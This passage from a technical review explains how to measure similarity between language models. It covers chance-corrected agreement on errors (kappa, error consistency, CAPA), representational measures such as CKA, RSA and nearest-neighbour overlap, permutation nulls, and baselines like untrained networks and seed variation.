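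When the two accuracies are equal, error consistency equals ρ. Geirhos and colleagues measured it partly on images unlike the classifiers' training data, such as silhouettes and line drawings. The classifiers' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were, but on two of the three kinds of altered image, their consistency with people's errors was close to zero.

Error consistency treats any two wrong answers to the same question as agreement. In Mishra and colleagues' example, it is a perfect 1 because the models fail on the same question, even though their wrong answers differ.

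### Agreement when both models are wrong

A direct remedy is to look only at questions that both models get wrong and count how often they give the same wrong answer:

agreement when both wrong = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both get wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares this measure with a baseline for chance agreement. Two models that chose evenly among the wrong options would match with probability 1/(k − 1) on a question with k options, and the baseline is the average of that probability over the questions. It was 1/3 for the four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 0.127 for a set from the Hugging Face leaderboard in which most questions had ten options. The measure averaged 0.60 for 71 models on HELM and 0.423 for 349 models on Hugging Face.

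The baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which is seldom true. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that one plausible wrong option can attract nearly every mistaken answer. If one option attracts 80% of mistaken answers and two others get 10% each, two models that err independently will match 66% of the time when both are wrong. Agreement above the 1/3 baseline is therefore good evidence that wrong answers are unevenly spread, but weaker evidence that the two models are especially alike.

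Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the temptation from data instead. To test one pair out of 38 models, they compute how often the other 36 coincide when wrong on each question. They average this into a rate h, and set the chance term at

chance agreement = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

The fraction is the probability that independent models are both wrong, given that at least one is. Tieman and Markou include questions that only one model gets wrong, because a second model is useful if it exposes the first one's mistakes. Their chance term includes the effect of any misconception that all 38 models share, so it is suitable for finding unusually similar pairs but not for testing whether language models in general resemble each other.

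### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined several of these ideas in Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), with which they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. CAPA uses the probabilities that models give to the options. Observed agreement is the probability that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own distribution:

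observed = average over questions of Σ q₁(o) × q₂(o)

where o runs over the options. Let ā₁ and ā₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The chance term imagines two models that are right at those rates and otherwise spread their probability evenly over the wrong options:

chance = ā₁ā₂ + (1 − ā₁)(1 − ā₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA is then (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). If an interface doesn't return the probabilities, one can assign a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others.

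CAPA distinguishes different wrong answers, as error consistency does not, and discounts agreement that comes from both models being right, as Cohen's kappa does not. In Mishra and colleagues' example it comes to 0.43. (They print 0.45, because their calculation leaves out the chance of matching on a wrong answer.)

### Inputs with no right answer

Error measures need an answer key, and a meaningless input has none. An experimenter could invent one by drawing a correct letter at random for each input. Every model's accuracy would then tend to 1/k, whatever its preferences, because the key is as likely to fall on one letter as on another. Putting 1/k into CAPA's chance term gives

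(1/k)² + ((k − 1)/k)² × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k² + (k − 1)/k² = 1/k

With four options, the uniform chance level is 0.25, so CAPA in the worked example would be (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.47. The models' shared tendency to choose A would count as agreement.

When the models choose the same letter, they are both right or both wrong. When they choose different letters, both are wrong if the key is one of the other two letters, which happens half the time. Observed agreement is therefore 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80, and the chance term is 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, so error consistency is also 0.47. The table compares the worked example with two models that have the same preferences but choose independently.

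| Measure, with a random key where one is needed | Chance term | Worked example | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.56 (joint error rate) | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Error consistency | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| CAPA | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Agreement when both wrong (uncorrected) | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

In the last column, the models' errors appear correlated even though the models choose independently, because both are scored against the same key. Both models usually choose A, so both are usually marked right on inputs where the key happens to be A and wrong on the rest.

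The same thing happens with real questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had 24 models answer 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time, so it appeared to know the questions whose correct answer was A. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the strongest grouping, apart from differences in overall skill, followed the letter of the correct answer (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16). Ali recommends moving the correct option through all four letters and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right every time. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing that on any question.

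Goel and colleagues deliberately leave letter preferences out of CAPA's correction for chance because multiple-choice options can appear in any order, so "A" is not a category like "cat". In one of their examples, two models choose the first option on both of two questions and are right once. They calculate a Cohen's kappa of 0 and a CAPA of 0.21, and consider kappa too low a measure of the models' similarity. That is reasonable if the options have content. But when a meaningless input is followed by four bare letters, the models can choose only between letters, and two models that always choose "A" have shown no sign of responding to the input.

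A different invented key would not solve the problem, because CAPA changes with the key even when the models' answers stay the same. If the key were always A, both models in the worked example would have an accuracy of 0.7, CAPA's chance term would be 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52, and CAPA would be 0.17, the same as Cohen's kappa. If the key were always B, CAPA would be 0.44.

The measures that can be computed without ground truth are raw agreement and Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas, with chance terms computed from the answers the models gave. CAPA's observed agreement also needs no answer key. Goel and colleagues describe a probabilistic Cohen's kappa that combines this observed agreement with a chance term based on each model's average probability for each answer. If two identical models give probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to the four answer choices on every input, their probabilistic kappa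 is 0 because their probabilities don't depend on the input, while CAPA with a random key would be 0.36.

Shared errors are harder to detect without an answer key, but it is sometimes possible. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error, whichever claim is true. If both accept only the false claim, Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of unlabelled answers can distinguish this from agreement on the truth without further assumptions. The method requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, so it could work on corrupted text that still makes a definite claim, but it fails on random strings.

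### Questions about invented concepts

A question about something that doesn't exist has no true answer either, but a model can still write an answer key for it. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects and to mark one of four options as correct. One question asks which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith". For half of the 8,840 questions, the model first wrote a textbook paragraph about the concept and then based the question on that paragraph. All 13 models then answered the questions without seeing these paragraphs.

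On questions written directly, the models chose the marked option 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% by chance. On questions based on a paragraph, the average was 86%.

"Correct" here means only that a model chose the option marked by the model that wrote the question, so the figures measure agreement between the two models. Letter preferences don't change the 25% baseline because the researchers shuffled the options, so a model that always answered "A" would still score 25%. Applying the kappa formula to the averages gives 0.39 for direct questions and 0.81 for questions based on a paragraph.

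However, shuffling doesn't remove clues in the wording. In questions based on a paragraph, most writers made the marked option the longest of the four more than half the time. The option to which an open model gave the highest probability as a reply matched the key on about a third of direct questions and about half of the others. The researchers tried 340 questions themselves and did much worse than the models. Length and probability explain part of the agreement, and the models evidently used other clues too.

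Older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or barely above chance. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well even before instruction tuning, so Zhou and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the pretraining text. That text probably includes many real exam questions, from which a model could learn what correct options tend to look like. If so, the questions are more like the training data than you would expect from their subjects. In a variant with questions about details of imaginary short stories, which are less like exam questions, writing the story first raised the score only from 54% to 58%.

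Refusals complicate the comparison because the scores cover only the questions a model answered. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the direct questions and 87% of those based on a paragraph. If it refused the strangest questions, its score may be too high.

A key written by a model also changes what CAPA measures. Two readers that each match the key 54% of the time would have a chance term of 0.54² + 0.46²/3 ≈ 0.36 if they put all their probability on the chosen option. CAPA subtracts this term because the truth normally explains why two models are both right. Here there is no true answer, and the readers' agreement on the writer's option is what needs explaining. A better way to compare the readers is to show them the options in the same shuffled order, ignore the key and compute Cohen's kappa on their answers.

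## Comparing what two models represent internally

Two models' activations may show whether they process an input in similar ways, even when both models give flat outputs. Each layer produces one activation vector per token, which has 4,096 entries in a typical model of 7 billion parameters.

Two models can share the way they arrange a set of inputs, but researchers can't compare their vectors entry by entry. The models may have different widths, and even at equal widths the 17th entry in one vector doesn't correspond to the 17th in the other. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, compared eleven models of about 7 billion parameters. They point out that one could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust its weights to compensate, so the individual axes have no special meaning. A researcher can directly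 compare the two arrangements of inputs, or fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's and see how well it works.

Either approach needs one vector per input from each model, but models with different tokenizers produce different numbers of vectors for the same text. Klabunde and colleagues used only the last token's vector, from which a model predicts the next token. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, averaged the vectors of all tokens.

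### Five measures

If each model gives one vector for each of n inputs, we can stack the vectors as the rows of two tables, X and Y, so that row i belongs to the same input in both. We then subtract each column's mean.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts from the distances between inputs within each model, D₁(i, j) and D₂(i, j):

RSA = rank correlation of D₁(i, j) with D₂(i, j) over all pairs i < j

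Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products, which are large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. In its usual linear form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one model's vectors onto the other's as closely as possible:

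Procrustes distance = smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

The tables must have the same width, so the narrower table is padded with zeros. Gröger and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity, 1 − distance/‖Y‖.

Linear predictivity allows any linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. It fits the map M on some inputs and tests it on the rest:

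M = the map with the smallest ‖X_fit − Y_fit M‖

linear predictivity = correlation of X_test with Y_test M

Separate test inputs are essential because a map with 4,096 coefficients for each predicted entry can fit 1,000 inputs perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common. The score also depends on which model is used to predict the other.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the set N(i) of the k inputs closest to input i in each model:

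overlap = average over inputs of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

The measures differ in which changes to a model's activations they ignore.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| RSA (ordinary distances) | Any change that keeps the order of all distances |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, and rescaling of all vectors by one factor |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation; also rescaling, if one first gives both tables the same overall size |
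| Linear predictivity | Any invertible linear map of the predicting model's vectors |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours |

A low score can therefore come from a difference that has no effect on what a model computes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for two networks that compute the same function, because they duplicate different units. Suppose two models represent the same two unrelated features, but one has m copies of the first and the other has m copies of the second. CKA is then 2m/(m² + 1), which is 1 when m = 1 and 0.20 when m = 10. Linear predictivity would be perfect in both cases.

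Measures that ignore the same changes can still disagree. Klabunde and colleagues ranked pairs of models by four measures, all unaffected by rotation and rescaling. On a set of common-sense questions, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.35. Falcon differed markedly from the other models by Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap, but much less so by the other two measures.

### Matching neighbours, different distances

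A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Take six inputs in three pairs, and three models that each place them on a line:

| | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 |

In every model, each input's nearest neighbour is its partner. Compared with model 1, the other two score as follows:

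| Measure | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA | 0.32 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Model 2 swaps the positions of the A and B pairs. Each input keeps the same nearest neighbour, but A is now about 10 from C instead of 20, and B is about 20 from C instead of 10. On a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' positions, which here is 0.50², or about 0.25.

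Model 3 triples the distance within each pair. RSA doesn't change because all 15 distances keep their order, and CKA hardly changes because the long distances between pairs dominate it. So two models can have a CKA of 0.99 even when nearby inputs are three times as far apart in one as in the other.

### The permutation null

Raw scores are also hard to interpret because some measures give unrelated models scores far above zero. If two unrelated models have width d and their activations vary equally in all directions, linear CKA on n inputs averages about d/(n + d). With a width of 4,096 and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the score, but wider models still tend to score higher by chance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a debiased version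 of CKA that removes this effect and can fall below zero. Nearest-neighbour overlap with k neighbours has a much lower chance level of k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

Searching for matching layers inflates scores further. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score.

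Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation null:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that row i of X and row i of Y now belong to different inputs. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers on the shuffled data, and keep the highest score again.
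4. Do this several hundred times. Pool the shuffled scores with the real one, sort them, and take the value c that lies 95% of the way up. With 500 shuffles, c is the 476th of 501 scores.
5. Rescale the real score to (score − c)/(1 − c), or to zero if it is below c.

A perfect match still scores 1, and any value that shuffling often produces scores 0. If the best raw CKA is 0.60 and c is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. All layers get the same shuffle because separate shuffles would destroy the resemblance between neighbouring layers. The search also has to be repeated, because Gröger and colleagues found in tests on pure noise that correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score still gave inflated results.

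A comparison with the null doesn't show why two models are similar, because shuffling the inputs removes any relation between their activations, including one that untrained networks would also show.

### Which trends survived

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs, on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability, before and after calibration:

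| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remained almost as strong, while the trends in the measures that use all distances became much weaker or disappeared. All 204 pairs were still more similar than expected by chance on both kinds of measure, but by CKA the more capable language models were no longer clearly more similar to the vision models.

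Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA with a narrow kernel, which gives weight only to inputs that are very close together. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration. The researchers concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and uses it. The trend might therefore survive more because neighbour overlap ignores the size of distances than because it is local. To separate the two, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, a global measure that also ignores it.

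To build the tree, one goes through all pairs of inputs from the closest to the farthest and links each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects it. The result is n − 1 links that join all the inputs. The measure is the share of links that two models have in common:

tree overlap = number of shared links / (n − 1)

You et al. call the tree global because it has to connect the clusters, whereas a list of nearest neighbours may stay within one cluster. In the worked example, each model's tree has five links. Models 1 and 2 share the three links within pairs but not the two between pairs, so their overlap is 0.6. Models 1 and 3 share all five.

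Calibrated tree overlap was above chance for all of the same 204 model pairs and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then required distances to agree as well. They divided each model's distances by a typical large distance (the 90th percentile) and gave each shared neighbour or link a weight:

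weight = exp(−|ln D₁ − ln D₂| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1, a pair of inputs whose distance differs by 10% between the models keeps 91% of its weight. At τ = 0.1 it keeps 39%, and at τ = 0.01 almost nothing. As a share of the scores without weights, the average calibrated scores were:

| τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
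| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Lower scores are unsurprising, since the weights can only reduce them and few separately trained models would match distances to within 1%. The change in how scores vary with model size is better evidence. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour overlap was 0.91 without weights, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.29 at τ = 0.0001. For tree overlap, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.65 to 0.13. If stricter tests had shrunk all scores by the same factor, these correlations would not have changed. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

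The part of this conclusion about distances agrees with Gröger and colleagues. The global part is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap largely repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. In the worked example, all three links that models 1 and 2 share connect an input to its nearest neighbour. The vision and language models shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number increases with model size.

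Shi and colleagues also question whether the global trend disappeared. The chance level c rises when a model's activations spread over more directions. If a small model has a raw CKA of 0.50 and a c of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.55 and 0.42, the raw score rises with size but the calibrated score falls from 0.29 to 0.22. For the first LLaMA models, calibrating the best score over all layers changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from properties of each model on its own. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend kept its direction after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether global similarity increases with model size, but the increase in shared neighbours has persisted after every correction so far. All of this evidence comes from comparing images with captions, so it may not apply to two language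 models that read the same text, let alone the same random string.

Neighbour overlap scores depend on the number of inputs, n. Adding inputs at a fixed k brings each input's neighbours closer, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues think this explains at least part of a reported collapse in neighbour overlap on larger test sets. They found that scores stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to n. Comparing overlap on ordinary text with overlap on random strings therefore requires the same n and k for both. Local scores also vary more than global ones with the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that, for image models, narrow-kernel CKA on samples of 30,000 images still varied slightly more than linear CKA on samples of 10,000.

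### Agreement among close and distant inputs

Wu and Khosla compared local and global agreement with a single formula. Their neighbourhood-weighted RSA ranks all distances once in each model, which gives each pair of inputs a rank u in one model and v in the other. It then computes a weighted correlation of the ranks:

NW-RSA = Σ W(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √(Σ W(u − ū)² × Σ W(v − v̄)²)

The sums run over pairs of inputs, and ū and v̄ are the weighted averages. The weight W is 1 if either input is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When k is large enough to include every pair, the formula gives ordinary RSA.

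They applied it to 16 language models, from BERT to Mistral 7B, on 10,000 sentences from each of two collections of web text. The average score across pairs of models was about 0.10 with the 50 nearest neighbours, 0.31 with the 2,000 nearest, and 0.53 over all pairs of sentences.

Agreement was thus much stronger globally than locally. This is compatible with the findings of Gröger and colleagues, who asked how similarity changes as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla compared global and local agreement within the same pairs of models. Both findings would be true if, for example, local scores rose from 0.05 for weak models to 0.15 for strong ones while global scores stayed at 0.50.

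The local measures also differ, because neighbour overlap depends on which inputs are close, while neighbourhood-weighted RSA depends on the order of the distances among those inputs. Two models could have the same ten neighbours for every sentence but rank them in unrelated orders. A low score on Wu and Khosla's measure is therefore consistent with the finding that models agree on neighbours but not on distances.

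Part of the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 may be statistical. Close pairs cover a narrow range of distances, so a little noise can change their ranking. But the formula does not always give lower local scores. Wu and Khosla obtained 1.00 locally and 0.14 globally in a simulation that kept the layout within each group of points but rearranged the groups, much like model 2 in the worked example.

### Collapse, outliers and surface features

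A model may respond to all random strings in nearly the same way, so that its activations vary mainly along one or two directions. This problem matters less on ordinary text, and it affects linear CKA most. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) attributes this to the CKA formula, which squares the strength of each direction, so the strongest ones dominate the score.

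Suppose two models share one direction with variance 100, which might reflect only the length of the string, and each has 99 other directions with variance 1 that are unrelated between the models. On a large sample, CKA is 100²/(100² + 99), or 0.99, while Procrustes similarity is below 0.01. RSA would also be high, because the shared direction determines most of the large distances. Neighbour overlap with a small k would be much lower, because many inputs have nearly the same position along the shared direction, so the other 99 directions determine which are closest.

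If a model instead gives many inputs nearly the same vector, neighbour overlap becomes the least reliable measure. Soares, Gawade and colleagues note in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) that ties in distance leave the set of nearest neighbours undefined. Rounding errors or the order of the inputs in a file would then determine which neighbours are selected.

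A few outliers can affect CKA as much as a collapse. If one of 1,000 inputs has a vector 100 times as long as the others in both models, CKA will be close to 1 even if the models represent the other 999 inputs in unrelated ways. If only one model has the long vector, and the other 999 vectors are identical in both models and spread evenly over 100 directions, CKA falls to about 0.02. Procrustes distance is also vulnerable because it uses the vectors' actual lengths. A single input affects only 0.2% of the pairs in RSA, and one that lies far from all others will hardly ever be among their nearest neighbours. But if one picks neighbours by inner product instead of distance, a very long vector can become the nearest neighbour of a large share of the inputs.

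To reduce the risk, You and colleagues clipped extreme entries and scaled every vector to length 1 before comparing. Soares and colleagues propose a measure that is robust to outliers by design. For each triple of inputs A, B and C, it checks whether the two models agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. Without ties, unrelated models agree on half of the triples, whatever their width or the number of inputs. If 1% of the inputs are outliers, they can change the score by at most about three percentage points.

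Surface features are harder to deal with because the similarity they produce is real but trivial. Two models may both group random strings by length, last character or share of digits. Suppose 1,000 strings form ten equal groups by last character, and both models place the groups far apart in ten perpendicular directions but arrange the strings within each group at random. Linear CKA would be close to 1 and RSA about 0.27. Neighbour overlap with k = 10 would be about 0.10, still ten times the usual chance level, because both models pick a string's ten neighbours from the same 99 strings.

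An ordinary shuffle doesn't reveal this, because it mixes the groups and so removes the trivial similarity from the null scores. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles when inputs come in groups. Shuffling strings only within groups that share a last character raises the null for neighbour overlap to 0.10, and the apparent agreement disappears. This works only for features the experimenter has thought of. The experimenter can rule out some of these beforehand, for example by giving all strings the same length and ending. Identical endings are especially important when using the last token's vector.

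### Refitting a map or keeping it

Unlike the other measures, linear predictivity and Procrustes distance involve a fitted map. A researcher who has fitted a map on ordinary text can keep it for the unusual inputs or fit a new one on them.

Fitting a new linear map on the unusual inputs tests whether any linear relation exists between the two models' activations there, even one quite different from the relation on ordinary text. Reusing a map fitted on ordinary text tests whether the same relation still holds, which is stricter and closer to what people usually mean when they say that two models represent something in the same way. Wu and Khosla fitted a map on intact text, then gave one model altered sentences and used the other model's activations for the originals as the target. This measures how much an alteration disturbs the relation between the models. Testing whether two models agree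 about an altered sentence would require giving it to both.

If a new map fitted to the unfamiliar inputs predicts well but the map fitted to ordinary text fails, the models' activations are still linearly related, though not in the same way as on ordinary text. If both maps fail, there is no sign of a linear relation on the unfamiliar inputs, provided there were enough of them to fit the new map.

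A high score with a kept map also needs checking, because correlation ignores a constant shift. The map could put every random string in the wrong region and still score highly, as long as it correctly predicts how the strings differ from one another. The average size of the errors would reveal the shift.

A map fitted on ordinary text and reused unchanged on new inputs can also fail for a reason unrelated to disagreement between the models. Representations may vary a lot on random strings along some directions in which they hardly vary on ordinary text. The fit had almost no data for estimating the map in those directions, so its predictions there are close to arbitrary. To check for this, one can measure how much of the variance on the new inputs lies in directions that also vary on ordinary text, and score the map on those directions separately.

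## Baselines that give an agreement or transfer rate its meaning

Suppose two models predict the same next token after 40% of random strings. They may be responding to the strings in similar ways, or both may predict a comma most of the time. They may also agree only slightly more often on ordinary prose, in which case the randomness of the strings hardly matters. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter needs baselines, which are measurements of what the rate would be if each explanation were true.

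### Mismatched inputs

The easiest baseline to run reuses outputs the experimenter already has. It compares model A's output on one string with model B's output on a different string. If the score is about the same as when both models get the same string, the agreement does not depend on what the strings contain, so it does not show that the models respond to them in the same way.

For chosen answers, a baseline from mismatched inputs adds nothing to kappa, because the average agreement over all possible pairings of inputs is exactly Cohen's chance term. For activations, this baseline is the permutation null. It is most useful for divergences, which have no built-in chance level. Suppose the average JS divergence between two models is 0.06 nats when both models get the same string. If it is 0.07 when they get different strings, matching the strings removes only 14% of the divergence, and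 the models look close mainly because their outputs hardly vary. If it is 0.40, matching removes 85%, so most of the closeness depends on the particular string.

As with the permutation null, the mismatched strings should have the same length and ending.

### A constant answer

Mismatched inputs can show that two models ignore their inputs, but not why their outputs then match. One possible reason is that both fall back on the same default. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines such a default, the optimal constant solution, as the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had no access to its input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data. If 70% of the training reviews were positive, the optimal constant solution predicts "positive" with probability 0.7 for every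 review.

The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, nearly all of them images, and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a second, simpler classifier to distinguish it from the training data. As the test sets became easier to distinguish, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant solution. This held for three loss functions. Networks that predicted a mean and a variance gave larger variances on less familiar inputs, as the constant solution requires, so the effect was not just outputs shrinking towards zero.

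Their explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions in its activations that training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, which are constants the network adds whatever the input. In the trained networks they examined, the bias terms alone produced an output close to the constant solution.

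In one exception, a classifier's predictions were further from the constant solution on images of digits altered specifically to fool it than on ordinary digits. In another, the predictions of a network that estimated age from photographs of faces moved towards the constant under blur but away from it under speckled noise, perhaps because the network responded to the rough texture as if it were wrinkles. The first exception is relevant to searched prompts because a program also selects them for their strong effect on a model.

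Kang and colleagues ran only one text experiment, using DistilBERT, a small, non-generative language model that they trained to classify Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs were ordinary reviews by other customers, and the researchers kept only those the classifier got wrong. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the constant.

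For a model that predicts the next token, the best blind answer is the frequency of each token in the training text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models store these frequencies along a single direction of the matrix that turns a model's final vector into token probabilities. This lets one split any prediction into two factors:

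probability of token t ∝ frequency(t)^λ × context term(t)

λ sets how much the token frequencies count, from no influence at 0 to full influence at 1. Averaged over 200 passages from Wikipedia, λ was high at the start and fell as the context grew. When the researchers switched to a different article partway through, λ jumped up and then fell again. When they shuffled the tokens of each passage, λ stayed high. They show this for only one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

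A high λ does not prove that a model's output equals the token frequencies, because the context term can still favour particular tokens. But *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that a model's less confident predictions tended to have a smaller KL divergence from the token frequencies. Two models trained on similar web text could therefore agree on random strings because they learned the same token frequencies. To check this, one can average each model's output over all the strings and compare the two averages with each other and with the token frequencies. If the two averages are as close to each other as the models' outputs on individual strings are, the agreement is no evidence that the models represent the strings in the same way.

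Fine-tuning can change a model's default answers to unfamiliar questions. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For questions that the original model could not answer well, one copy's target answers were spread evenly over A to D, and the other's were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, each copy's predictions approached its own distribution of these target answers. With reinforcement learning, the default depended on the reward for abstaining. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so guessing at random among four letters scored −1.75 on average. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more often if abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained more often if it scored 0.

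Agreement between two assistants on unfamiliar questions could therefore depend on whether their developers treated hard examples the same way. However, these experiments used well-formed questions, so a garbled prompt may not trigger the same default.

### Untrained networks

The permutation null cannot tell learned similarity from similarity that networks with random weights would also show, and the latter can be large.

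*Convergence Without Understanding* compared trained and untrained networks for 14 of its 16 models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The untrained networks were more similar than the trained ones, both by CKA and by nearest-neighbour overlap. The overlap was 0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained ones, while chance would give about 0.006 with five neighbours among 800 problems. Both overlaps would easily pass a permutation test, even though the untrained networks had learned nothing.

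The researchers attribute this similarity to shared architecture, but the text itself probably contributes too. The problems came from four test sets with different formats, and a random network will often give similar activations to texts that share many tokens. Two random networks can therefore agree on which problems are neighbours without any training.

The trained models' low average CKA comes from their later layers. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. The earlier layers were about as similar as the untrained networks (0.864), so the low average doesn't show that training only makes models less similar. An untrained baseline should therefore use the same layers as the trained score, along with the same architecture, tokenizer and inputs. The difference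 between the two scores should not be treated as the learned part, because training may replace the initial similarity with a different kind.

### The seed reference

Two models can share an architecture, training text and objective and differ only in their random seed. Their agreement shows how much of the difference between any two models might be due to chance in training. Without this baseline, a researcher could attribute ordinary variation between training runs to a difference in data, size or developer.

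On the scale of Kishino and colleagues, runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds diverge by 0.12 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 0.007 across pairs of runs. Pythia-410M diverges from Pythia-1B by 0.28 bits per byte and from Pythia-6.9B by 1.7. The divergence between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B is only a little over twice what a change of seed produces, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to size.

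The seed figure leaves out two runs, seeds 3 and 4, because they were much further from the other runs than those were from one another. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained the extra runs, had flagged the same two in *PolyPythias*. Both runs had a sudden jump in training loss and a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 17 of those include seed 3 or 4. A researcher with only two runs of this model would have had a 38% chance of including an outlier, which would have made the seed reference far too lenient. A seed reference needs several runs and is best reported both with and without any failed ones.

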